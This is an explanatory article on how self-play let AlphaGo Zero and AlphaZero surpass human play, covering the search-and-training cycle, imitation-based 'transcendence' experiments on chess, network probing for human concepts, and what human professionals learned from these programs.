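# Self-play from known rules: how game programs exceeded human data, and whether language models can do the same

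## Learning from human examples and learning from play

Self-play trains a computer program on experience it generates by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. The best-known examples are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go, and AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both reached a superhuman level without training on any human games.

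Most other learning systems depend on human data, meaning records of what people did or wrote. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained on a very large amount of human text. The two DeepMind programs have therefore become the standard example in arguments over whether a machine can learn more than its human sources knew, and whether language models could do so in the same way.

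### The basic terms, with Go as the example

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. One player's gain is the other's loss, both see the entire position, and nothing depends on chance. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game of perfect information. Chess and shogi are of the same type, but poker is not, because players hide their cards.

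A program can learn such a game by imitation. Its developers collect positions from strong players' games and train a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) on them, adjusting the numbers so that the network gives a higher probability to the move the expert chose. The network is trained only to match the expert, so even an expert's blunder counts as the correct answer. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on language models that play chess, distinguishes these models from chess engines because the models are trained to maximise the likelihood of the recorded moves, not the chance of winning.

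Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples from an expert. The program acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to good scores. In Go, the score comes only at the end of the game and is determined by the rules alone. The program still needs an opponent, and in self-play it plays against itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is and improves when it does.

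In a game program, a policy assigns a probability to each possible move. A value is an estimate of the final result from a given position, such as the chance that the player to move will win. Strong programs combine the two with search, looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move.

Game programmers and players usually measure playing strength on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in rating into an expected score. A side rated d points higher should take 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points, which is about 76 per cent when d is 200 and 91 per cent when d is 400. Only differences within one pool of players are meaningful, so a 1500 rating on one chess website may not represent the same strength as a 1500 on another.

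### From checkers to the AlphaGo Zero paper

Self-play is decades older than AlphaGo Zero. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved by playing itself. It used a method he devised, now called temporal-difference learning, in which the program corrects its estimate for one position towards its estimate for a later one, without waiting for the end of the game. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, tried learning from human examples and learning from self-play on backgammon. His Neurogammon imitated the moves from 400 games in which he had played both sides, and it reached an intermediate human level. His TD-Gammon of 1992 learned from its own games, 1.5 million of them by the 1993 version, and played just below the level of the best humans, though it still used input features that Tesauro had designed by hand. Programs took much longer to match the best players at Go.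 They had remained around strong amateur level for years, and experts thought a grandmaster-level program was at least a decade away when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). AlphaGo first imitated human moves and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero skipped the human games and began from random moves (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

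*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaGo Zero by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, says that expert data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner". It says that reinforcement learners train on their own experience instead, "in principle allowing them to exceed human capabilities". The words "may" and "in principle" hedge both claims. To support the claim about a ceiling, the paper cites a 1984 book on expert systems, which are programs that engineers built from rules dictated by specialists. It does not cite any experiment on networks that learn by imitation.

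To compare self-play with learning from human games, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It picked the human move in 60.4 per cent of test positions, a record at the time, and it predicted the moves of professionals better than the self-play network did. Yet the self-play program, which learned without human games, was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting its training. Predicting expert moves well is evidently a different skill from playing well. The experiment shows that imitating those games led to weaker play than self-play did, but it doesn't show that imitation can't produce stronger play than that of the people imitated.

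### Three meanings of "exceeding human data"

The phrase covers three achievements, and a program can manage one without the others.

The plainest is a matter of results: the program beats every person whose games it trained on. Ratings settle this, at least roughly.

People also use the phrase when a program makes moves found nowhere in the data. Even a beginner does this regularly once the opening is over, so it is not impressive in itself. CSSLab (2020), a research group at the University of Toronto that builds human-like chess programs, notes that the vast majority of positions in real games occur only once. Novelty becomes interesting when a program finds a good move that generations of players overlooked in a familiar position. The usual example is AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences in Go.

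In the most demanding sense, a program exceeds human data only if it has learned a true and useful pattern in the game that none of the people who supplied the data knew. Winning does not establish this, because a program can beat everyone simply by avoiding the mistakes people make when their attention lapses.

A network's strength of play is a poor guide to what it has stored. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves for a given player rating. They gathered more than a million positions in which it predicts a serious blunder at a low rating setting and the best move at a high one. They then trained simple classifiers to detect, from the network's internal activity, whether each of 172 chess concepts, such as a threatened piece, was present on the board. The classifiers were right about 96 per cent of the time, and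 their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. When the team retrained only the network's last layer, the share of best moves at the lowest setting rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. Maia-2 did not exceed its data here, because it had trained on players of all levels and the team chose positions that it already solved at a high setting. But a network that plays like a novice may have stored much more than one would expect from its rating, so finding out what it has learned requires evidence other than match results.

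### How an imitator can outplay the people it imitates

A program can outplay everyone in its training data without self-play. Maia, the predecessor of Maia-2, is a set of nine networks trained on human games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, reports that each network plays above the band it trained on. The explanation it gives is that playing Maia 1100 resembles playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

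Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this observation into a theory and tested it. Let k players each have a policy f₁, …, fₖ, and let R(f) be the average reward a policy earns. Transcendence means that the trained model f̂ does better than the best of them:

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

In the basic set-up, a randomly chosen player supplies the move for each position, so a perfect imitator reproduces the average of the k players' policies. Its reward is then the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. Under these assumptions, exact imitation never transcends the best player, even with unlimited data.

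The result depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how a program draws moves from its policy. At temperature 1, the program draws moves in proportion to their probabilities. Near 0, it always takes the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players it imitates. Suppose that each of a hundred players finds the best move in some position 60 per cent of the time and otherwise makes a different mistake from the others. A program that imitates them exactly also finds the best move 60 per cent of the time at temperature 1, but near 0 it finds it every time. If 60 per cent of all choices instead fall on the same mistake, the program makes that mistake every time at a temperature near 0. The method therefore works only when the errors are scattered. Zhang and colleagues proved that it can work with a single player who errs at random, and with several players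 who are each good at different positions.

For the test, Zhang's team used about a billion games from the chess website Lichess and trained networks of 50 million parameters on only the text of the moves and results. The training data included no boards, rules or player ratings. Each network trained only on games by players rated below a cap. The team then had it play the chess engine Stockfish and rated it on Glicko-2, a system related to Elo. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. At higher temperatures, their advantage over the players they learned from disappeared, as the theory predicts. The gain came from a minority of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. That fits the way weak players lose, by making one disastrous move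 after a run of reasonable ones.

The model capped at 1500 did not transcend. Zhang's team suspect the reason is a lack of variety in its training data. In positions common enough to measure, players' choices were most varied in the data capped at 1000 and least varied in the data capped at 1500. On this reading, a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player with noise added, but a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. This account is plausible, but it rests on only three datasets. The team also write that their paper offers no evidence that denoising could let a model produce solutions beyond the ability of a human expert.

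Later work found other ways for an imitator to get ahead of its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained language models on text by simulated experts about a made-up world, so that they controlled exactly what each expert knew. They distinguish three mechanisms:

- Denoising is the majority vote again. With 100 experts who each had only 20 per cent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. The experts' errors were independent by construction, which real misconceptions often are not.
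- Selection works even when non-experts share the same misconceptions, provided that people write mostly about what they know. With enough such experts the model came close to perfect accuracy, although each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts.
- Generalisation means joining facts that no single expert held together. If one expert knows where a person was born and another knows which river runs through that town, the model can name the river at the person's birthplace. This proved much harder. Accuracy was 34 per cent, against 20 per cent for a simple shortcut, and it passed 60 per cent when the model wrote out the intermediate step.

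Generalisation comes closest to producing knowledge that no person had, since none of the experts could have answered the question. But every ingredient of the answer was still in the data. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover "skill discovery", which means finding an ability that none of the sources had even in part. People usually credit AlphaGo Zero with this kind of discovery.

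The advantage from voting doesn't seem to extend to the highest levels of play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) observes that imitation predicts human moves well but may not match the strength of expert players. In both chess and Go, adding search to an imitating network produced stronger play. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024; the lead author is a different Zhang) describes Allie, a chess network trained on 91 million human games. With a small amount of search, averaging about 50 simulated continuations per move, Allie played about evenly with opponents rated 2500, which is grandmaster level. The versions without search were much less evenly matched. Strong players calculate ahead, but the record of a game contains only the moves they chose, not the calculation. Allie's policy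 and value came entirely from human games, but the search that improved its play also used the rules, which determine where each possible move leads.

A program that learns by imitation can also reach positions its training did not cover. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes this problem in chess networks that learn to copy a searching program and then play without search. Their own play leads them to different positions from those in the games they learned from. A program that trains on its own games has less of this problem, because it trains on the positions it reaches.

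### How language models learn

A language model goes through both kinds of training in turn. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast collection of human text, and so learns to imitate a great many people at once. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, an automatic checker or a judge (a person or another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The experiments on transcendence concern only the imitation stage. Developers who use self-play normally add it at the reinforcement stage, after the network has already learned from an enormous amount of human data.

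## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn

AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and improved by repeating a cycle of search, play and training. It played against itself, searching before every move. Training then adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the search results and its estimate of the outcome came closer to the actual result. The next games used the adjusted network, which made the searches stronger. Silver and colleagues describe this cycle in the AlphaGo Zero paper.

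### How the program chooses a move

The network takes a position s and produces two outputs, (p, v). The policy p consists of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value v is a number between −1 and +1, where +1 means the player to move is certain to win and −1 means that player is certain to lose.

The program could simply play the move with the highest probability, but it runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) first. "Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling, because earlier Go programs judged a position by playing fast, random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero has no need of random games, since v provides an estimate directly. Its search builds a tree of possible continuations, in which each branch is a move and leads to the position after that move. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before every move, which took about 0.4 seconds.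 Each simulation has four steps:

1. Select. Starting from the position on the board, the program follows the branch with the highest score, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
2. Expand. It adds branches for the legal moves in that position.
3. Evaluate. The network computes (p, v) for the position, and the probabilities in p become the "priors" of the new branches.
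4. Back up. The program goes back along the path it took, adds one visit to each branch and includes v in that branch's average value.

The program uses the rules of Go throughout, to find the legal moves and the positions they lead to.

An empty board allows 361 placements and then 360 replies, so merely listing every pair of opening moves would take about 130,000 positions. A search of 1,600 simulations covers only a small part of them, and the score in the first step determines which part. For each move, the program keeps the number of visits so far (N), the average of the values backed up through it (Q) and the prior (P). It counts values from the viewpoint of the player choosing the move. It then follows the move with the highest

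Q + c · P · √ΣN / (1 + N)

where ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores. Q favours moves that have turned out well. The other term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits accumulate.

Suppose that ten simulations have passed through a position with three moves, and that c is 1:

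| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.237 | 0.337 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.316 | 0.616 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.158 | −0.042 |

The network initially preferred A, but the program now follows B, which has done better so far and has had few visits. If this simulation ends in a position where the opponent has a strong reply, with a value of −0.60 for the player choosing between A and B, B's average falls to (0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60)/3 = 0 and its score to 0.249. A then has the higher score, 0.349, so the next simulation follows A. If later simulations reach a good answer to the opponent's reply, B's average rises and the program goes back to visiting B.

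A move with a prior close to zero gets almost no bonus, so the search might never try it, and training would then push its probability even lower. To prevent this, DeepMind mixed random noise into the priors of the moves available on the actual board. A quarter of each prior came from the noise and the rest from the network. The search can still drop a bad move after a few visits.

### What the network trains on

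After the simulations, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. If, after 100 simulations, A has 20 visits, B has 75 and C has 5, then π is 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, whereas the network's own probabilities, p, were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program uses π as the target for p in this position.

In general, π is proportional to N^(1/τ), where τ is a temperature like the one in the experiments on imitation. AlphaGo Zero used a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game to vary the games. After that it used a temperature near 0, so it played the most visited move.

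The program plays on in this way for both sides until both pass, one side's position is hopeless enough to resign, or the game reaches a maximum length. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every position in the game becomes a training example made up of s, π and z, with z counted from the viewpoint of the player to move there. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

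l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. For a position the network valued at v = 0.1, the error is 0.81 if the player went on to win and 1.21 if the player lost.

The second term measures how far p is from the target π. In the example it is 1.12 with the network's original probabilities, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the network gave 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. In the last term, θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers. This term discourages large values of θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual positions. The c here is a different constant from the one in the selection rule.

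Training pushes p towards the moves that the search visited most, even in a lost game. The result z is a target only for the value, so a win doesn't directly reward the moves that led to it. The result influences the choice of moves later, when new searches use the improved value. The original AlphaGo's policy network, by contrast, first learned to imitate human moves and was then trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusted its move probabilities according to the results of its games.

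DeepMind ran playing, training and testing in parallel. The best network so far played itself in batches of 25,000 games, and training drew positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one and replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent. If the two were equally strong, the new network would win that many by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

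### Why the cycle leads to improvement

Silver and colleagues describe the cycle as a form of policy iteration, a classic method for decision problems that alternates two steps. Policy evaluation estimates how good each position is for a player following the current policy. Policy improvement uses those estimates to choose better moves, which gives a new policy to evaluate.

In AlphaGo Zero, the search starts from the network's move probabilities and usually finds much stronger moves, because the network can often judge a position correctly even if it misjudged the move that led there a few moves earlier. For example, the network might give a high probability to a move that loses a group of stones, but a low value to the position in which the stones are gone. The results of self-play games are used to evaluate positions, since they show how often a player who searches wins from a given position.

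Training then makes the network reproduce both results without a search. In the example, the program needed many simulations to find that B was good, but the trained network gives B a high probability in one evaluation. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts by favouring B and can spend its simulations on what follows B, or on finding a flaw in it. Each round of search therefore builds on the results of earlier ones.

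The network improves only if the search produces move probabilities that differ from the network's own, and this doesn't always happen. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open program that learns in much the same way. Wu notes that if all moves have the same value, the selection rule distributes visits roughly in proportion to the priors, which are the network's own move probabilities. The training target is then roughly what the network already predicts. Wu also cites informal experiments suggesting that a search with too few simulations stays close to the priors, so the policy hardly improves. At the start of training, the network's values are random too, so reliable information can come only from finished games.

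When a problem is small enough for a table to hold the value of every position, exact policy iteration provably never makes the policy worse. This guarantee does not cover a neural network that learns from samples, because a change that improves its play in one position can worsen it in another. Earlier researchers had reported that programs trained by self-play could cycle through the same strategies or lose skills they had learned. Silver and colleagues saw neither problem in their experiments with AlphaGo Zero, whose rating rose smoothly throughout training.

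Researchers had already combined some of these parts. Silver and colleagues cite work by Guo and others on Atari video games, in which a network learned to copy the output of a tree search. The search did not use the trained network, so it did not improve.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a similar method, Expert Iteration, developed independently of DeepMind. A slow tree search, called the expert, finds strong moves. A neural network, called the apprentice, learns to generalise from those moves and then guides the expert's next searches. The paper tests the method on the board game Hex.

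Their paper appeared in May 2017, five months before the one on AlphaGo Zero. By then DeepMind was already using its own version in AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals online in January 2017 and had the same learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero. So neither group could have taken the idea from the other's paper.

### The two training runs of AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random play. The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained over several months and defeated Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, with two hours of thinking time per player, as in the games against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs across many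 machines.

In the second run, which lasted about 40 days, the network had twice as many layers and the program played 29 million games against itself. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. In a separate tournament with five seconds per move, it was rated 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Its 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master corresponds to an expected score of about 87 per cent, close to the 89 per cent it scored in the match.

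The paper reports no games between AlphaGo Zero and people. The evidence that it was superhuman is indirect but strong, because it beat AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, and Master had won 60–0 against leading professionals. Ratings calculated only from games between related programs come out unrealistically high, so DeepMind connected the ratings to human strength by including the results of earlier AlphaGo versions against Lee Sedol and the European champion Fan Hui.

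The match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master comes close to testing whether human games help. Both programs had the same type of network, but Master started from human games and also used hand-designed input features and the fast random games. AlphaGo Zero won without any of the three, but the result doesn't show which of them held Master back, or whether starting from human games would have been a handicap by itself.

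### The comparison with a network trained on human games

DeepMind also compared AlphaGo Zero more directly with a network of the same design trained on human games. This network trained on games from the online Go server KGS for three days, the same length as AlphaGo Zero's first run. For each position, the training target was a probability of 1 for the move the human had played and 0 for every other move. The loss had the same form as AlphaGo Zero's, but the value error counted for a hundredth as much, because networks trained on a fixed collection of games tend to memorise who won.

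On a separate collection of professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network from the three-day run. The larger network from the 40-day run predicted 51.3 per cent.

The human-trained network also played better at first, because the self-taught player had started from random moves. The self-taught player overtook it within a day.

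The paper contradicts itself about which network was better at predicting who would win professional games. The main text says it was the human-trained network, but a table at the end gives that network an error of 0.207 and the self-taught one an error of 0.177, where lower is better. If the table is right, the self-taught network was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win. That would fit its greater playing strength, but the contradiction makes it unwise to rely on either version.

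Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The lower accuracy is consistent with that, but it could also arise when several moves are about equally good and the two networks tend to choose different ones.

The experiment kept the network's design fixed but changed several other things at once. The human-trained network learned from amateurs, according to the paper's tables, while the self-taught one learned from a program that soon played far better. The human-trained network's target in each position was a single move, while the self-taught network's target was a set of probabilities that also reflected the alternatives. The human games were a fixed collection, whereas self-play kept producing new ones as the player improved. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of self-play's advantage came from stronger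 examples, more informative targets or a fresh supply of games.

### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

AlphaZero uses the same cycle with a few changes that make it less specific to Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, list them:

- Chess and shogi games can be drawn, so z can also be 0, and the value estimates the expected result rather than the chance of winning.
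- A Go position stays equivalent when someone rotates or reflects the board. AlphaGo Zero used this to turn each training position into eight. Chess and shogi lack this symmetry, because pawns move only forwards, for instance, and AlphaZero does without it in all three games.
- AlphaZero has no test matches between old and new networks. A single network trains continuously, and its latest version plays all the games.
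- The settings are the same for every game, apart from the amount of exploration noise and the schedule that controls the size of the training adjustments.

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, starting from random play, and used 5,000 TPUs to generate the self-play games. AlphaZero first outperformed the chess program Stockfish after four hours and the shogi program Elmo after two. Nine hours of chess training on that many chips amount to about five years on a single chip, so training was short more because of the hardware than because the method learns quickly.

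| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 computer world champion | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 computer world champion | won 91.2 per cent of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | won 61 per cent of games |

Each side had three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move. These results replaced those in an earlier paper by the same group, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which reported matches of only 100 games at one minute per move.

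AlphaZero clearly beat Stockfish at chess, but by a smaller margin than the wins and losses alone would suggest. With 839 draws, it took about 57 per cent of the points, a lead of roughly 50 Elo points. Draws are common between very strong chess players and keep rating differences small. The programs also ran on different hardware because Stockfish could not use TPUs, and there is no exact way to equalise such a match. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of prepared openings. It won from each of the most popular human openings, so its success didn't depend on reaching a few favourable positions.

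AlphaZero showed that the method works in Go without the shortcut of rotating the board. However, its opponent was the weaker, three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero trained on twice as many positions per step. DeepMind did not report a match between AlphaZero and the 40-day version.

### What open programs confirmed

DeepMind released neither program, so outside confirmation had to come from people who rebuilt the method. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presented an open version of AlphaZero for Go, which Facebook had trained for about two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs). It won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives a statistical lower bound of about 83 per cent for the program's true win rate against such players. The 20 games are therefore enough to show that the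 program was better than these professionals, but not by how much.

Leela Zero relied on volunteers who donated computing time. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), it reached a superhuman level in Go, and the project's approach also worked in chess. Leela Zero is a less independent confirmation than ELF OpenGo because it trained partly on games generated with ELF OpenGo's networks, as Wu notes.

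Wu's KataGo shows that the method does not need a large company's resources. It started from random play and passed ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about a fiftieth of ELF's computation. It won 239 of 400 games against ELF when both sides used the same number of simulations. KataGo had some help that AlphaZero lacked, including input features specific to Go and training targets for the final score and for who owned each point, but it used no human games. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still counts it among the best open Go programs, although researchers have trained opponents that exploit weaknesses in its play.

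## What the programs learned that people did not know

Researchers examined the moves that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero came to play more often, and the activity inside their networks, to find out whether the programs had discovered anything that people didn't know, which match results alone can't show. They also tested whether strong players could learn from the programs.

### AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences

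Go players usually begin in the corners, where surrounding territory takes the fewest stones. Over the centuries they have worked out joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that give both sides a fair result. AlphaGo Zero started without any of them, so Silver and colleagues could record when each one first appeared in its self-play games.

After 3 hours of training, the program played much like a beginner, concentrating on capturing stones. After 10 hours it still favoured a weak corner move. By 19 hours its games showed the fundamentals, such as which groups of stones can survive and how to claim territory. During training it also rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals use. At 47 hours the joseki it played most often was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner that the opponent has begun to claim. It later switched to a variation that,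 according to the paper, nobody had known before.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order than people do. Ladders are among the first things a beginner learns, but the program understood them only much later in training. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, so the stones zigzag across the board. The attacker captures the group at the edge unless it first connects to a friendly stone. Silver and colleagues call the late learning surprising but don't explain it. One likely reason is that the sequence is long. A person who knows the pattern can follow the diagonal by eye, but a search that can't yet tell which moves matter would have to find dozens of correct moves in a row before it reached the capture.

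### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

A program's moves alone don't show how it judges a position, so McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They defined a concept as any function that computes a number from a position, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how freely the pieces can move. They took many of these functions from the chess engine Stockfish and wrote 116 more.

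The team collected positions from 100,000 human games, calculated the concepts for each position and recorded the network's internal activity. For each concept and each layer of the network, they then fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the numbers in that layer. A layer has 16,384 numbers, and the fitting method favoured formulas that used only a few of them. This made it harder for the probe to work out a complicated concept by itself. For concepts with a range of values, the team measured success on new positions by

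r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. As a check, the team also trained some probes on the board position alone, to see how much the network had added, and trained others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

Probes found many concepts in the network. From the tenth layer on, after 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests the network looks at least one move ahead without any search. Some concepts, especially those about pawns, were missing or hard to detect.

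A few concepts, including threats, were easiest to detect in the early or middle layers and harder near the output. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a different chess network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 per cent. The networks may use human-like concepts as intermediate steps towards something less familiar, or they may store the same information in a form that a simple probe can't read.

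A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the concept, because the probe might be detecting something that merely tends to occur with it. A probe's errors can still be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. The scoring function can ignore a capture in progress because Stockfish's search will deal with it, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes the capture into account.

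### How AlphaZero's chess developed

McGrath and colleagues repeated the measurements throughout training, which showed when AlphaZero acquired each concept. They also tried to predict the network's value for a position from a few concepts. Material (the pieces each side has left) began to matter in these predictions after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. Standard opening moves became common between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, and by 128,000 the relative values of the pieces were close to those in chess textbooks.

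Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions from different stages of training before he saw these measurements. He noticed that the version from 16,000 steps lost because it misjudged the value of material, while the version from 32,000 evaluated it well. The version from 64,000 steps was better at evaluating king safety, and the one from 128,000 was better at predicting which attacks would succeed. His observations broadly match the probe results.

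White's first moves became more varied over the history of human chess but less varied as AlphaZero trained, largely because the two had different starting points. The team measured this variety using entropy, which converts to a number of equally likely moves. In recorded human games from before 1800, that number was about 1.3, because nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn, though this figure rests on just 135 games. By the end of the twentieth century it was 3.7. AlphaZero's number fell from 20 to between 7 and 8. It could only fall, because an untrained network gives all 20 possible first moves about the same probability.

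The Berlin Defence, one of Black's replies to a common opening called the Ruy Lopez, is a better example of a real difference. Players long thought it slightly worse than the usual reply, a pawn move to a6, and it became fashionable only after Kramnik championed it at the top level. AlphaZero came to favour the Berlin soon after learning the basics.

However, it did so in only two of four training runs, which differed in their random starting numbers. In those two, the network gave the Berlin Defence a probability of around 90 per cent, while in the other two it gave the pawn move a probability nearly as high. Chess theory now considers the replies about equally good, so even a very strong preference can be an accident of training. The same might be true of AlphaGo Zero's new joseki. A player that strong would hardly favour a bad sequence for long, but the new sequence isn't necessarily better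 than the one it replaced.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts without a human definition. They represented a concept as a weighted combination of the numbers in a layer, much as a probe does. To find candidates, they looked for combinations that separated the continuation AlphaZero chose from weaker ones in its search.

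Most of the candidates failed one of two tests:

- **Teachability.** The team trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it then chose the stronger program's moves in other positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** The team checked whether they could reconstruct the concept more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest.

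Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both tests. The first test matters because a combination that fits a few positions may be a coincidence or too specific to help anyone in other positions.

Four grandmasters then took part in a three-phase study. They first chose moves, without help, in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those positions. Finally they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last phase than in the first.

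This is the most direct evidence that even chess experts can still learn from AlphaZero. But the study was small, and some of the improvement may have come from chance or from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The correct answer was AlphaZero's move, so the players showed that they had become better at predicting its moves, which is not quite the same as winning more games. The novelty test is also limited, because a concept can be rare in human games even if some player has thought of it, perhaps as an unusual combination of familiar ideas.

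### What changed in professional Go

The evidence from professional Go is on a much larger scale, but it doesn't come from a controlled lesson. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with KataGo's own choice.

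The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs appeared in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier. As the collection of past games grew, the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any previous game had tended to come later, but after 2016 this trend reversed.

New moves also got better. Before the programs arrived, a new move lowered the player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards the difference was about 0.1 points, even though the other moves had improved too.

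Players might simply have memorised what the programs play. Several results suggest that this is at most part of the explanation:

- About 60 per cent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too.
- Play improved between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had already reached a sequence not seen before, so there was little to memorise.
- Players also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line.
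- When the team added 600,000 program moves to the record of earlier play, the increase in new human sequences hardly changed.

The study can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, although the timing makes it likely. Judging play with KataGo also favours players who have adopted its style, whether or not each change makes them stronger. Professionals evidently learned from superhuman programs, but the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had started from human games, and the study does not show how much of what professionals learned came from self-play without human data.

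### Positions that self-play missed

KataGo also makes mistakes that most human players would avoid. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues trained another program to beat it. This attacker learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo, so it became good at exploiting KataGo's errors without becoming good at Go in general. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It could still win when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, about 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training.

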